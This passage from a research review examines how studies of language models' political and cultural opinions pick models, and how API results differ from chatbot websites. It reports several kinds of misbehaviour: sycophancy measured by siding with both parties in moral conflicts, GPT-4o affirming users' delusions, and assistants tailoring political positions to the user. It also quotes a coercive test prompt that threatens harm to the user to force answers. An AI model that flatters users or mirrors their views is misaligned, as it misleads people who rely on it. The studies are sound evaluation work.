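A small set of models can also be enough when the claim is about the test rather than the models. Chalkidis chose two models "rather than many" because he wanted to know whether the way researchers write prompts changes the political stance they measure. He compared prompts built from fixed templates with prompts that a language model had written to resemble real users' requests. On a scale from −2 to +2, where negative scores favour urgent climate action, GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.63 on neutral requests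 for information built from templates and −0.39 on those written by the language model. A difference like this in one model is enough to show that the way prompts are written can matter. Using only two models also let him report every combination of topic, task and user stance separately, whereas with more models he would have relied more on averages. He leaves open whether the gap is as large in other models.

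The argument for studying a single product depends on testing the version its users get. Timoneda defines his subject as the whole assistant, including the developer's hidden instructions and filters. But he reached three of his six systems through APIs and ran the other three, which have open weights, on local hardware. For Google, he tested Gemma, although Google's public assistant is Gemini. His results are good evidence about those six systems but weaker evidence about what people see in the corresponding apps.

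### When a closed model is enough

Michaelov and colleagues offer the most detailed framework for choosing between closed and open-weight models. They start from the conclusion a researcher wants to draw and identify three problems with closed models.

The *versioning problem* is that the model may change or disappear, so past answers may not predict future ones. The *credit assignment problem* is that outsiders cannot tell whether an answer comes from the model itself or from hidden instructions, a filter or a web search. The *information restriction problem* is that researchers usually see only the final text, not the probabilities of other answers or the model's internal calculations.

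The table applies their framework to research on opinions.

| Aim | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that something can happen | A chatbot once endorsed a ban on abortion | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Model X usually agrees with left-wing statements | Only if researchers can deal with versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Model X is further left than model Y | Only if they can also deal with credit assignment | Yes |
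| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Training on human ratings moved model X to the left | Only if they can deal with all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Certain internal features produce left-wing answers | No | Sometimes; researchers may also need the training data or code |

The conditions in the third column are hard to meet in practice. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that lets researchers select an exact version, promises lasting access to it and assures them that they can rely on both. If a company did, researchers could evaluate and compare closed products as complete systems, but they still could not say why the products behaved differently.

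Under the framework's checklist, attributing a trait to a model counts as a general claim, so "ChatGPT is left-leaning" goes beyond showing that a behaviour is possible. Authors who make such a claim about a closed system need a strong justification. One accepted justification is that the study concerns how people interact with AI and the system is among the most prevalent. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat a missing justification as valid grounds for rejecting a paper.

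They argue that high reported performance is not enough reason to prefer a closed model, because outsiders cannot reliably check the comparison. They also reject ease of use as a reason, arguing that it is unclear what anyone learns from an easy study with unreliable conclusions. They point out that several companies now run open-weight models for researchers at low cost.

Their framework is about access, so it gives little guidance on how many models a study needs. A researcher could follow it fully while studying a single Llama model and learn nothing about Claude.

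### Starting small and open

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, recommend four considerations:

- **Openness.** Researchers should check whether they can download the weights, and whether the developer has also released the training data and code.
- **Footprint.** This covers a model's size and the computing power it needs. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs about 35, while common consumer graphics cards have 8 to 12. Stoltz and colleagues advise using the smallest model that does the job, because more people can then repeat the study and it uses less energy.
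- **Training data.** Researchers should ask who wrote the text, in which languages, and whether the developer had the right to use it. English makes up nearly half of the web archive Common Crawl in a typical month, and younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text.
- **Architecture and fine-tuning.** Researchers should know what kind of model it is and how its developer trained it further. Training on people's preferences between answers, for example, raises the question of whose preferences they were.

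This advice is for social scientists who use a model as a tool, for instance to summarise political speeches. They can use any model that does the task accurately, and they can check its work against examples they have labelled by hand. When researchers study a model's own opinions, they cannot substitute a small open-weight model for ChatGPT, and they have no list of correct opinions to check the answers against. The last two considerations apply better to these studies than the others do, since training data and human preferences are plausible sources of a model's opinions.

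### A checklist in which the reason is optional

GUIDE-LLM is a reporting checklist for behavioural and social science. Its website presents it as a way to describe, among other things, "why specific methodological choices were made", but the required part has no general item on why researchers chose their model.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) makes it optional for researchers to justify their choice of model or compare their results with those of other models. In a first round, 68 experts rated a list of possible items. In a second, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each one, and fourteen items received the required majority of more than two thirds. The items on justifying the choice of model and comparing results across models fell short of that majority, so they appear only as optional items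 in the online version. Feuerriegel and colleagues say they want to promote transparency, not to prescribe which models researchers use.

The notes to one required item encourage authors who tested several models to explain briefly which one they used in the final study and why, but authors can complete the required part by describing their models precisely. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed form of this kind, with model identifiers, access dates and settings.

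The optional item on model choice lists performance, transparency, reproducibility, ethical considerations and other reasons, such as cost. A model's wide use is not on the list, but an author could enter it under "other". The table summarises Marks and Vollberg's entry for this item.

| Line on the form | What Marks and Vollberg entered |
|---|---|
| Performance | gpt-5-nano belonged to OpenAI's "frontier model family" when they first collected data, and it was efficient enough for the long runs |
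| Transparency | Blank |
| Reproducibility | Blank |
| Ethical considerations | Blank |
| Other | Kimi K2.5 was at the top of the model list on OpenRouter, a gateway to many developers' models, and seemed different enough from gpt-5-nano; seven others represent the main developers at different levels of capability; one base model tests whether the patterns exist before assistant training |

The entry lets readers compare each reason with the finding that depends on it. The first two reasons are fairly weak. gpt-5-nano belonged to a frontier family but was the smallest GPT-5 model, and the entry does not explain how OpenRouter ordered its list. Yet only the two models chosen for these reasons took part in every condition. They are therefore the only evidence that ratings become almost proportional to the amount of money when a model is shown all the outcomes together.

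The other choices are easier to defend. Eight of the nine assistants rated gains more intensely than equal losses, and this result is more convincing than one from two models because the assistants come from a range of developers. The base model has the clearest purpose, which is to test whether the pattern depends on assistant training. It showed the same pattern, which suggests that assistant training is not the only cause, though Marks and Vollberg call this evidence preliminary.

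GUIDE-LLM's instructions recommend completing the form during the study. This is especially useful for model choice, because a reason written down before the results are known cannot have been made up to fit them.

### Where the guides disagree

The three guides give different weight to the same reasons.

| Reason | Stoltz and colleagues | Michaelov and colleagues | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost or easy access | Favour small models, partly because more people can rerun them | Not enough if it leads to unreliable conclusions | Acceptable if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks |
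| High performance | Distrust general benchmarks and advise testing on the task itself | Reported performance alone cannot justify a closed model | One of the listed reasons |
| Open weights | Start with an open model | Use one whenever possible | One point to consider |
| Wide use | Not one of the four considerations | Can justify a closed model in research on social effects | Not listed |

Researchers use models for different purposes, which explains much of their disagreement about which ones to choose. A sociologist who needs 10,000 speeches labelled can reasonably choose the cheapest model that labels them well. A researcher who wants to know what ChatGPT tells voters about immigration has to test ChatGPT, even if it is expensive and OpenAI discloses little about it.

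The guides also differ on whether researchers should compare several models. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide for psychologists, advises researchers to track results across model families and versions, and to compare base models with fine-tuned ones. It cites "stark differences" between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in reproducing cultural patterns. GUIDE-LLM makes such comparisons optional. Neither GUIDE-LLM nor Michaelov and colleagues set a minimum number of models.

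## Do the tested models match the chatbots people use?

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT favoured the political left, and the *Washington Post* and *Forbes* covered the study in August 2023. The researchers ran the Political Compass Test 100 times, shuffling its 62 statements before each round. ChatGPT had to answer each statement as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and its own answers mostly resembled the Democrat's. The researchers also reported a lean toward Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the UK, and they extended their warning to "ChatGPT, and LLMs in general".

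In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that Motoki and colleagues had not tested ChatGPT. The prompts had gone through the API to text-davinci-003, an older model that, according to the critics, neither the free nor the paid version of ChatGPT used. Motoki and colleagues chose it because OpenAI described ChatGPT as based on the GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003. They had also asked ChatGPT whether it used that model. It answered no, but it gave two figures for its own size that differed by a factor of more than 200, so its answer was poor evidence.

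Narayanan and Kapoor then put the 62 statements to ChatGPT themselves. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52, and GPT-3.5 on 33. When they made it choose a multiple-choice option, both versions gave a direct answer about 80 percent of the time. The original study's prompt, which required a bare list in a fixed format, produced no refusals. The prompt therefore explains part of the disagreement, so using the wrong model was not the study's only problem. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that the result depended on the order of the questions. When he asked for the average Republican's answer before the average Democrat's, the model's "own" opinions mostly matched the Republican's.

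Motoki and colleagues' data came from a different system, but they may still have been right about ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it might well express liberal views to users, and other researchers had already concluded that it did. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a January 2023 preprint in which a team from Munich and Hamburg attributed a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation" to ChatGPT.

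The nearest thing to a reply is *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025). They refer to the model in the 2023 study simply as GPT-3.5 and respond to a different complaint, that nobody talks to a chatbot in multiple-choice answers. They had GPT-4 write paragraphs from average, left-wing and right-wing perspectives on themes from a Pew survey. On most themes the "average" paragraph was closer to the left-wing one, but on American military supremacy it was closer to the right-wing one.

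This time they used a dated snapshot, GPT-4-0314, from the family that ran the paid version of ChatGPT. They still reached it through the API, and they say in a footnote that they use "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" interchangeably. The tested model was much closer to the public chatbot than in 2023. Whether the results apply to the chatbot depends on how much its answers differ from those of the same model reached through the API, which nobody had measured on a large scale at the time.

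### Weighting results by use

The same footnote justifies the choice of OpenAI's chatbot by its popularity, citing a 2023 estimate that ChatGPT held 60 percent of the market for AI tools, while competitors from Character, Google and Perplexity together held less than 19 percent. Those shares are too old to describe 2026. More recent figures put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in 2026.

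A user count is not a market share. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question and Gemini fifty counts once for each, and a worldwide total may hide large differences between countries. With each product's share of the relevant conversations in a country, a researcher could calculate a weighted average:

$$\bar{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of product $i$, $w_i$ is its share of conversations, and the shares add up to 1. The table gives an example with invented numbers for five imaginary assistants in two imaginary countries.

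| Assistant | Left-leaning answers | Share of conversations, country X | Share of conversations, country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 12% |
| B | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| C | 50% | 8% | 6% |
| D | 40% | 6% | 70% |
| E | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| **Weighted average** | | **69.6%** | **45.8%** |

A study that counted each assistant equally would report left-leaning answers 50 percent of the time. People would get left-leaning answers in about 70 percent of conversations in country X, where A dominates, but in fewer than half in country Y, even though each of the five assistants behaves the same way in both countries.

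Errors in measuring a product also matter more when that product dominates. If the score for A is 10 points too high, the unweighted average is off by 2 points and country X's average by 7. Adding a sixth or seventh minor assistant to the panel would do little to fix that, so the researcher would do better to check that the score for A matches what A's users see.

Weights based on usage may also need to distinguish between versions of the same chatbot. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, most people used the free version of ChatGPT, which offered only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 gave opinions far more readily than GPT-4, so a test of the paid version would have made ChatGPT seem more reluctant to give opinions than it was for most users.

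### The same questions by API and by chat

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough comparison of chatbot websites and APIs in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the company's website and its API.

The researchers used nine benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring rule. Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, and for these they used 858 especially informative questions instead of the full 28,659. The other three cover social stereotypes, factual reliability across many subjects, and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They ran every question five times through each route.

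Wang and colleagues put most of their work into ruling out trivial explanations for any difference between the website and API answers. They opened new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, and started each question in a fresh chat. They submitted the website and API versions of a question within seconds of each other, in case a company updated its model in between. They turned off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, which did not allow this, so they added an instruction not to search. They stripped the formatting from the website's answers and scored both sets the same way.

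Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse on the website, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points when the researchers tested both through the API. Testing the right model through the API may therefore give results about as far from the chatbot's as testing the previous version would.

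The website's answers were also slightly less consistent than the API's. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time on the website, compared with 96.9 percent through the API.

The order of the systems also changed. The rank correlation between the API and website rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was only 0.11 on a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92 and 96 percent, so tiny differences decided the order. It was 0.96 on the factual reliability test, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent. By analogy, an API study may be a fair guide to which of two chatbots leans further left if they are far apart, but a poor one if they are close.

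#### Siding with the user

The sycophancy test is the one most closely related to opinions, and it produced the largest gap. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version rewritten to reverse the moral position. A system that tells both posters they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system did this, calculated from the published scores.

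| System | Through the API | On the website | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4 | 55.8 | +28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2 | 33.2 | +19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 31.9 | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 33.8 | +10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2 | 24.4 | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4 | 21.2 | +7.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4 | 29.4 | −3.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 took both sides in about a quarter of cases when tested through the API, but in more than half on the website. GPT-5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven models through the API but the fifth most sycophantic on the website. Its rank changed because most of the other models were more sycophantic on the website, while its score barely moved, and that small change could be due to chance.

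The overall average of 3.4 points understates the problem for research on attitudes. On school-level science questions, where all the systems score near 100 percent, the gap was about a third of a point. The simple average of the eight gaps excluding sycophancy is about 2.4 points. One test cannot establish that social judgements always change more than factual answers, particularly as the stereotype test showed a gap of only 2.2 points. But the sycophancy result is a reason not to assume that an opinion score will carry over just because a maths score does.

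#### Trying to imitate the website

Researchers could keep using the API if they could make it behave like the website. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One was to add the website's hidden instructions, or system prompt, to the API requests, using approximate copies that are publicly available for five of the seven systems. The answers became less consistent, much like the website's, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, and there was none for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gap on the sycophancy test.

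They also varied the amount of reasoning and two settings that control randomness, one of them temperature. The randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons, where it changed accuracy by 2.2 points. These trials covered four models and two benchmarks but not the sycophancy test, so they don't show whether different settings would have made the API more likely to side with the user.

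The study's main weakness is that the website and the API may not have used the same model. Companies don't generally reveal which version runs on their website, so Wang and colleagues matched each system to the closest name in the API documentation. Some of the gap may therefore come from different models, not from anything the website adds. This is a serious problem for explaining the gap, but it matters less for deciding whether an API study describes a chatbot, because outside researchers have to match the names in the same way and would run into the same difference.

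The results also come only from paid subscriptions, including business accounts for ChatGPT. The test questions were short, and chatbots may behave differently in long conversations.

### Long conversations and personality tests

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used long conversations of 20 turns each to test whether ChatGPT encourages people who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios, some about vaccines or UFOs and others about mania or delusions of grandeur. The researchers ran every scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5, on both the ChatGPT website and the API, for 56 conversations in all. On the website, research assistants copied each message across by hand.

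Two assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, doing worse on the website.

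Kirgis and colleagues used two API models that OpenAI offers specifically so that developers can evaluate how ChatGPT behaves, so matching the models was less of a problem than in most studies. However, the sample is small, and the graders agreed only moderately (their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41). The API model for GPT-5 had also behaved very differently two months earlier, so part of any difference between the API models and ChatGPT may be due to changes over time.

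Together, this result and the sycophancy results show that the difference between API and website scores changes direction from one model to the next, so a researcher cannot simply subtract a few points from an API score to get the website's score.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, the Russian-language study with 22 models, used psychological questionnaires, which resemble opinion surveys more closely. Fifteen volunteers pasted 11 questionnaires into the chatbots they normally used, and the researchers compared the answers from seven chatbot models with answers they had collected through APIs. The API answers showed less hostility and aggression. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the websites to have stricter safety measures.

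This comparison is hard to interpret because the API and chatbot tests differed in more than how the models were accessed. The volunteers' chatbots had memory functions, and the volunteers had been using them for months. The API prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the chatbot prompt asked for an accurate one. The paper also describes the seven models as the same in both tests, but its list of API models omits Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini, two of the models that volunteers used.

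The volunteers also filled in the questionnaires, and their scores had an overall correlation of 0.63 with their chatbots' scores. This could happen even if chatbots do not take on their users' personalities, because the correlation was calculated across 40 scales, and most people score low on some, such as those for severe symptoms, and higher on others. The scores of a chatbot that described an average person would therefore correlate with nearly everyone's. A better test would check whether each chatbot resembles its own user more than it resembles the other 14 users.

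A chatbot's memory of its user could still affect its answers a great deal. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which identical prompts got different answers from a bare model and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. If so, even a careful test on the website with a new account does not show how the chatbot answers regular users.

Evidence on political opinions is thinner, because none of these three studies asked about taxes, immigration or abortion. The 2023 dispute included a comparison of an API model and ChatGPT on the same political statements, but the model, the prompt and the access route all differed. A cleaner test would give the same political questionnaire to matched systems through both routes, using Wang and colleagues' controls.

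Such a test would be slow. The researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' websites. At that rate, putting each of 62 statements to one chatbot 100 times, in a new chat each time, would take a little over five days. The companies' terms of use may also forbid the automation. The API is faster and gives researchers more control, which largely explains why opinion studies rely on it.

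### What only the developer can measure

Even a perfect test of the website would not show what people ask the chatbot. A chatbot that takes sides on abortion but is rarely asked about it may have less political influence than one whose everyday advice is slightly slanted. Only the developer can see the full range of conversations, which model answered each one, and what the chatbot had stored about the user.

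Some chatbot features are also unavailable through the API. Kirgis and colleagues note that ChatGPT has a router that sends especially sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and that researchers cannot test this automatically on a large scale.

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate based on real use. Its staff had first written about 500 test questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". They defined five kinds of bias:

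- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under evaluation, graded the answers from 0 to 1. OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias.

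That percentage sounds negligible, but its denominator includes every recipe, translation and piece of code. OpenAI itself attributes the low rate partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. What a reader would want to know is the rate among political conversations. If a share $p$ of responses concern politics, and all the biased responses are among them, then

$$\text{rate among political responses} = \frac{\text{rate among all responses}}{p}.$$

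OpenAI's announcement does not give the share of responses that are political. If it is 1 percent, an overall rate of 0.01 percent means that 1 percent of political responses are biased, and if it is only 0.1 percent, then 10 percent of them are. At that overall rate, a billion responses would include 100,000 biased ones.

The estimate also depends on the score above which OpenAI counted a response as showing bias. There must be such a threshold, because even the example answers that OpenAI's staff wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The announcement does not give the threshold, the size of the traffic sample or the sampling method. The evaluation left out answers that used web search, and its detailed test questions were in American English.

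An outside researcher can check part of this, because the definitions of the five kinds of bias are public, along with ten example questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. The researcher could write similar questions, put them to ChatGPT on the website and have people or another company's model grade the answers. Such a study could test OpenAI's claim that strongly worded liberal questions make its models' answers more biased than strongly worded conservative ones do. It could also test the claim that GPT-5 scores about 30 percent lower for bias than its predecessors, while the older models remain available.

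Outsiders cannot check the traffic estimate themselves, however, because they do not have the conversations. OpenAI would have to let an auditor draw a sample, or at least publish the sample size, the cut-off score and the share of political questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that AI companies should publish regular transparency reports because outsiders could not otherwise know which questions to test.

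## Do findings from a few models hold for others?

When a study reports that a chatbot leans left, the direction of the lean generalises to other models better than its size or the chatbot's willingness to take a side. Models from many developers lean the same way on the common political tests, but they differ a great deal in how far they lean and in which questions they will answer.

### Which way models lean

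Sakhawat and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on politics. Nearly all of the 26 models they tested scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass Test, which combines left-wing economics with permissive social views. The paper gives the share as 96.3 percent, but 25 of 26, the count Timoneda cites, is 96.2 percent. No model scored in either right-wing quarter, so even the exception was left of centre on economics. The instructions told the models to put analysis ahead of refusing or hedging, so the result shows which side they take when pressed.

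All seven open-weight models that Exler and colleagues tested on the German Wahl-O-Mat also agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones. But models that lean the same way can behave very differently. Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to all but three of the 38 statements in English, and its agreement with the parties ranged only from 51 to 59 percent. Llama 3 70B's agreement was 79 percent with the Left party and 25 percent with the far-right AfD.

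Studies of cultural values also agree on the general direction in which models lean. Sukiennik and colleagues compared ten American and Chinese models with 20 countries and found that the models' values were closest to those of the United States. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* used a map that places countries by their residents' answers to ten survey questions. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half.

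The ten models were split on the map's vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values. Four fell on the traditional side and six on the secular side, with GPT-4o-mini at −1.72 and Qwen2.5-3B at 3.96. Testing only one model would have shown the shared lean toward self-expression on the first axis, but the result on the second would have depended on which model was tested. All the questions were in English, so the lean toward self-expression may be weaker in Chinese or Arabic.

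Grok is the clearest exception to the left-leaning pattern. In Timoneda's audit of six assistants, Grok 4.3 usually took no position on whether abortion should be legal, but when it did, its answers favoured restriction. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), those answers averaged about 4 for strongly liberal users and almost 0 for strongly conservative ones. Grok's answers also opposed Catalan independence whatever the user's view, as Spanish conservatives do. xAI's leadership had presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too progressive, so a study without Grok would leave out the developer most likely to depart from the pattern.

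Models' political lean may also depend on the task. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A model that agrees with a broad statement about fairness may still reject a specific bill with a specific cost.

### Whether models answer at all

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues measured how often ten models, all now old, would take a side on the Political Compass Test, which has four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral choice. An answer was valid if it picked exactly one option. One version of the prompt did not insist on a choice. Four others did, ranging from an instruction to answer only with the label to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

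| Model | Valid answers when not pressed | Valid answers when pressed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or none |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None from one, 1 of 62 from the other | At least 80.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Most with the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 6.5% for 7B, 45.2% for 13B, 70B in between | Complied with plain instructions but not with the warnings |
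| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most with the mildest instruction |

The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers and found that 95 percent included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. But 63 percent went on to argue both sides, 22 percent argued for only one, and 6 percent refused to discuss the matter. Scoring all invalid answers as neutral would therefore have been wrong for about a fifth of them.

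These differences limit which models can have a political score. The test needs a complete set of answers, so a model that does not choose an answer to every question cannot be scored. When Röttger and colleagues went on to test the effect of rewording the questions, they used only Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5, the two of their ten models that had given the most valid answers. Averages over such a panel describe models that comply with the test, and the others might not have chosen the same side.

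Refusals are also concentrated on particular topics. In *Measurement Validity*, Llama 3.1 8B declined under all 30 versions of the instructions to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, though it answered the other eight questions. The panel's average on abortion therefore leaves out a model because abortion is controversial.

#### Six assistants, 7,500 conversations

One main outcome of Timoneda's 2026 audit was whether a system answered the user's question. In this preregistered experiment, scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems. Each user outside the control group revealed a randomly assigned view through seven turns of small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Users in the control group asked without revealing anything first. There were 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic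 and type of user.

Two of the six systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also judged the answers. They agreed on 93.9 percent of answers, and Timoneda's main results held when he used either judge alone. The judges counted an answer as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. The table gives the results for abortion.

| System | Answers with no position | Who got a position, and which |
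|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Nearly everyone; strongly liberal for liberal users, moderate on average for strong conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | A minority; liberal except for strong conservatives, who got near-total opposition to abortion |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | A minority; liberal for everyone, more so for liberals |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | A minority; restrictive on average |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Strong conservatives in 35% of answers, other users in about 3% |
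| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | Nobody |

GPT-5.5 readily gave opinions on abortion and adjusted them to the user, while Gemma stayed out of the debate. A study of only one of them would have been accurate about that model, but its conclusions about AI in general would not have held for the other.

Averages can make these systems look more alike than they are. If a researcher scores refusals as 5, the middle of the scale, all the systems except GPT-5.5 look roughly neutral. But an average of 5 could come from a system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced view, or one that tells each side what it wants to hear.

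Low answer rates also make it harder to tell whether a model's position moves toward or away from the user's. Timoneda's estimate of how far Claude's position on abortion moves with the user is based on 65 answers, compared with 649 for GPT-5.5. In a severe test, he replaced every refusal with whichever extreme score would most weaken the result. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's tendency to move toward the user held up. For the other models, the missing answers could in principle reverse the pattern.

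A system's behaviour on one topic also does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. GPT-5.5, Gemma and Mistral behaved much the same on Catalan independence as on abortion. But DeepSeek, which rarely answered on abortion, usually answered on Catalan independence and sided with the user. Claude treated conservatives differently on abortion but not on Catalan independence, where it took no position in 96 percent of its answers. On climate change and Nazism, where there is a settled answer, five of the six systems kept to it for every kind of user.

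Timoneda added a question about pineapple on pizza to check whether the systems could take sides when nothing was at stake. All six moved toward the user's taste, so he concludes that they hold back on politics as a matter of policy, not because they are unable to take sides. The evidence is weaker for Mistral, which still gave no view of its own in 58 percent of its pizza answers.

The two studies suggest that a developer's name is a poor predictor of whether its models will take a position. In January 2024, OpenAI's models were among the least likely to take a side without pressure, and Mistral's were the most likely. In 2026, GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93 percent of its answers and Mistral Small 3.2 in 22 percent. The comparison is loose because one study used a multiple-choice test and the other used conversations about a single topic.

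### How far apart models are

To say that one model leans further than another, a researcher has to show that the gap is larger than the changes in each model's own answers. *Measurement Validity* compares the two with a noise-to-signal ratio, calculated separately for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. On the top line, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread over ten repeat runs of the same prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread over 30 versions of the instruction that precedes the question. The versions differ in tone and in small details, such as whether the model should answer as an "average" or a "typical" person. On the bottom line, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the average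 answers of the 12 models. A ratio above 1 means that noise within one model exceeds the differences between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations with enough answers (42 percent), and above 2 for 14 of them. It depended heavily on the question. The median ratio was 0 for an index of personal autonomy, because many models gave the same answer every time, and 1.38 for whether abortion is justifiable. The ratio also varied within a model family. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for GPT-4o-mini.

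Changing the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, more than the 1.7 units between it and GPT-4o under the neutral instruction. A researcher who used a different tone with each model could therefore report a difference between them that came mostly from the tone. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, moved by no more than 0.11 units.

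The 42 percent figure is probably an overestimate. The formula adds the two kinds of noise, but independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so the usual method of combining them would give a smaller total. The ratio also describes a single run with a single instruction. Averaging a model's answers over all 30 versions would give a steadier score and distinguish some models that look the same in one run. The finding is most damaging for studies that ranked models using only one wording.

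Sakhawat and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Differences between their 26 models account for 90 to 96 percent of the variation in political scores, which they take as evidence that political positions are stable traits. But the rest of the variation came only from repeating the same prompt. They did not reword the questions, and rewording substantially changed two models' scores in the earlier experiments by Röttger and colleagues. Both results can be true if models answer consistently when asked in the same way but change their answers when asked differently.

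#### When models play a role

Many researchers ask a model to answer as a member of some group, and hope that other models' answers would change in a similar way. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Each model answered a 40-item questionnaire on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and concern for others' welfare, then answered it again when told to respond as one of eight kinds of person. The paper reports how far each model's scores moved.

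The female persona did not move any of the ten values in the same direction in all seven models. The male persona did so only for benevolence, the value of caring for people close to oneself, which all seven models gave less weight. Many of these shifts were small, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. The right-wing persona produced larger and more consistent changes. It moved three values in the same direction in all seven models, and another six in six of the models.

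Even then, the size of the change varied widely. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the right-wing persona raised the achievement score by 4.19 points in Qwen3-235B but lowered it by 0.14 in the smaller Qwen3-30B. It raised the power score by more than two points in six models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it in gpt-oss-120b. In both families, the result from one model would have wrongly predicted the direction of the change in the other.

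Song and colleagues also measured values from the probability that a model would write each of several realistic replies to everyday questions. With this method, the models agreed about half as often on how a persona changes values as they did with the questionnaire. Part of the agreement on the questionnaire may come from its wording, which makes it easy to recognise what each item measures and give the stereotypical answer for the persona.

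### What predicts a model's values?

If models differ, knowing which features explain the differences would let researchers test a few well-chosen models and make an informed guess about the rest. The findings of three studies on this question appear incompatible.

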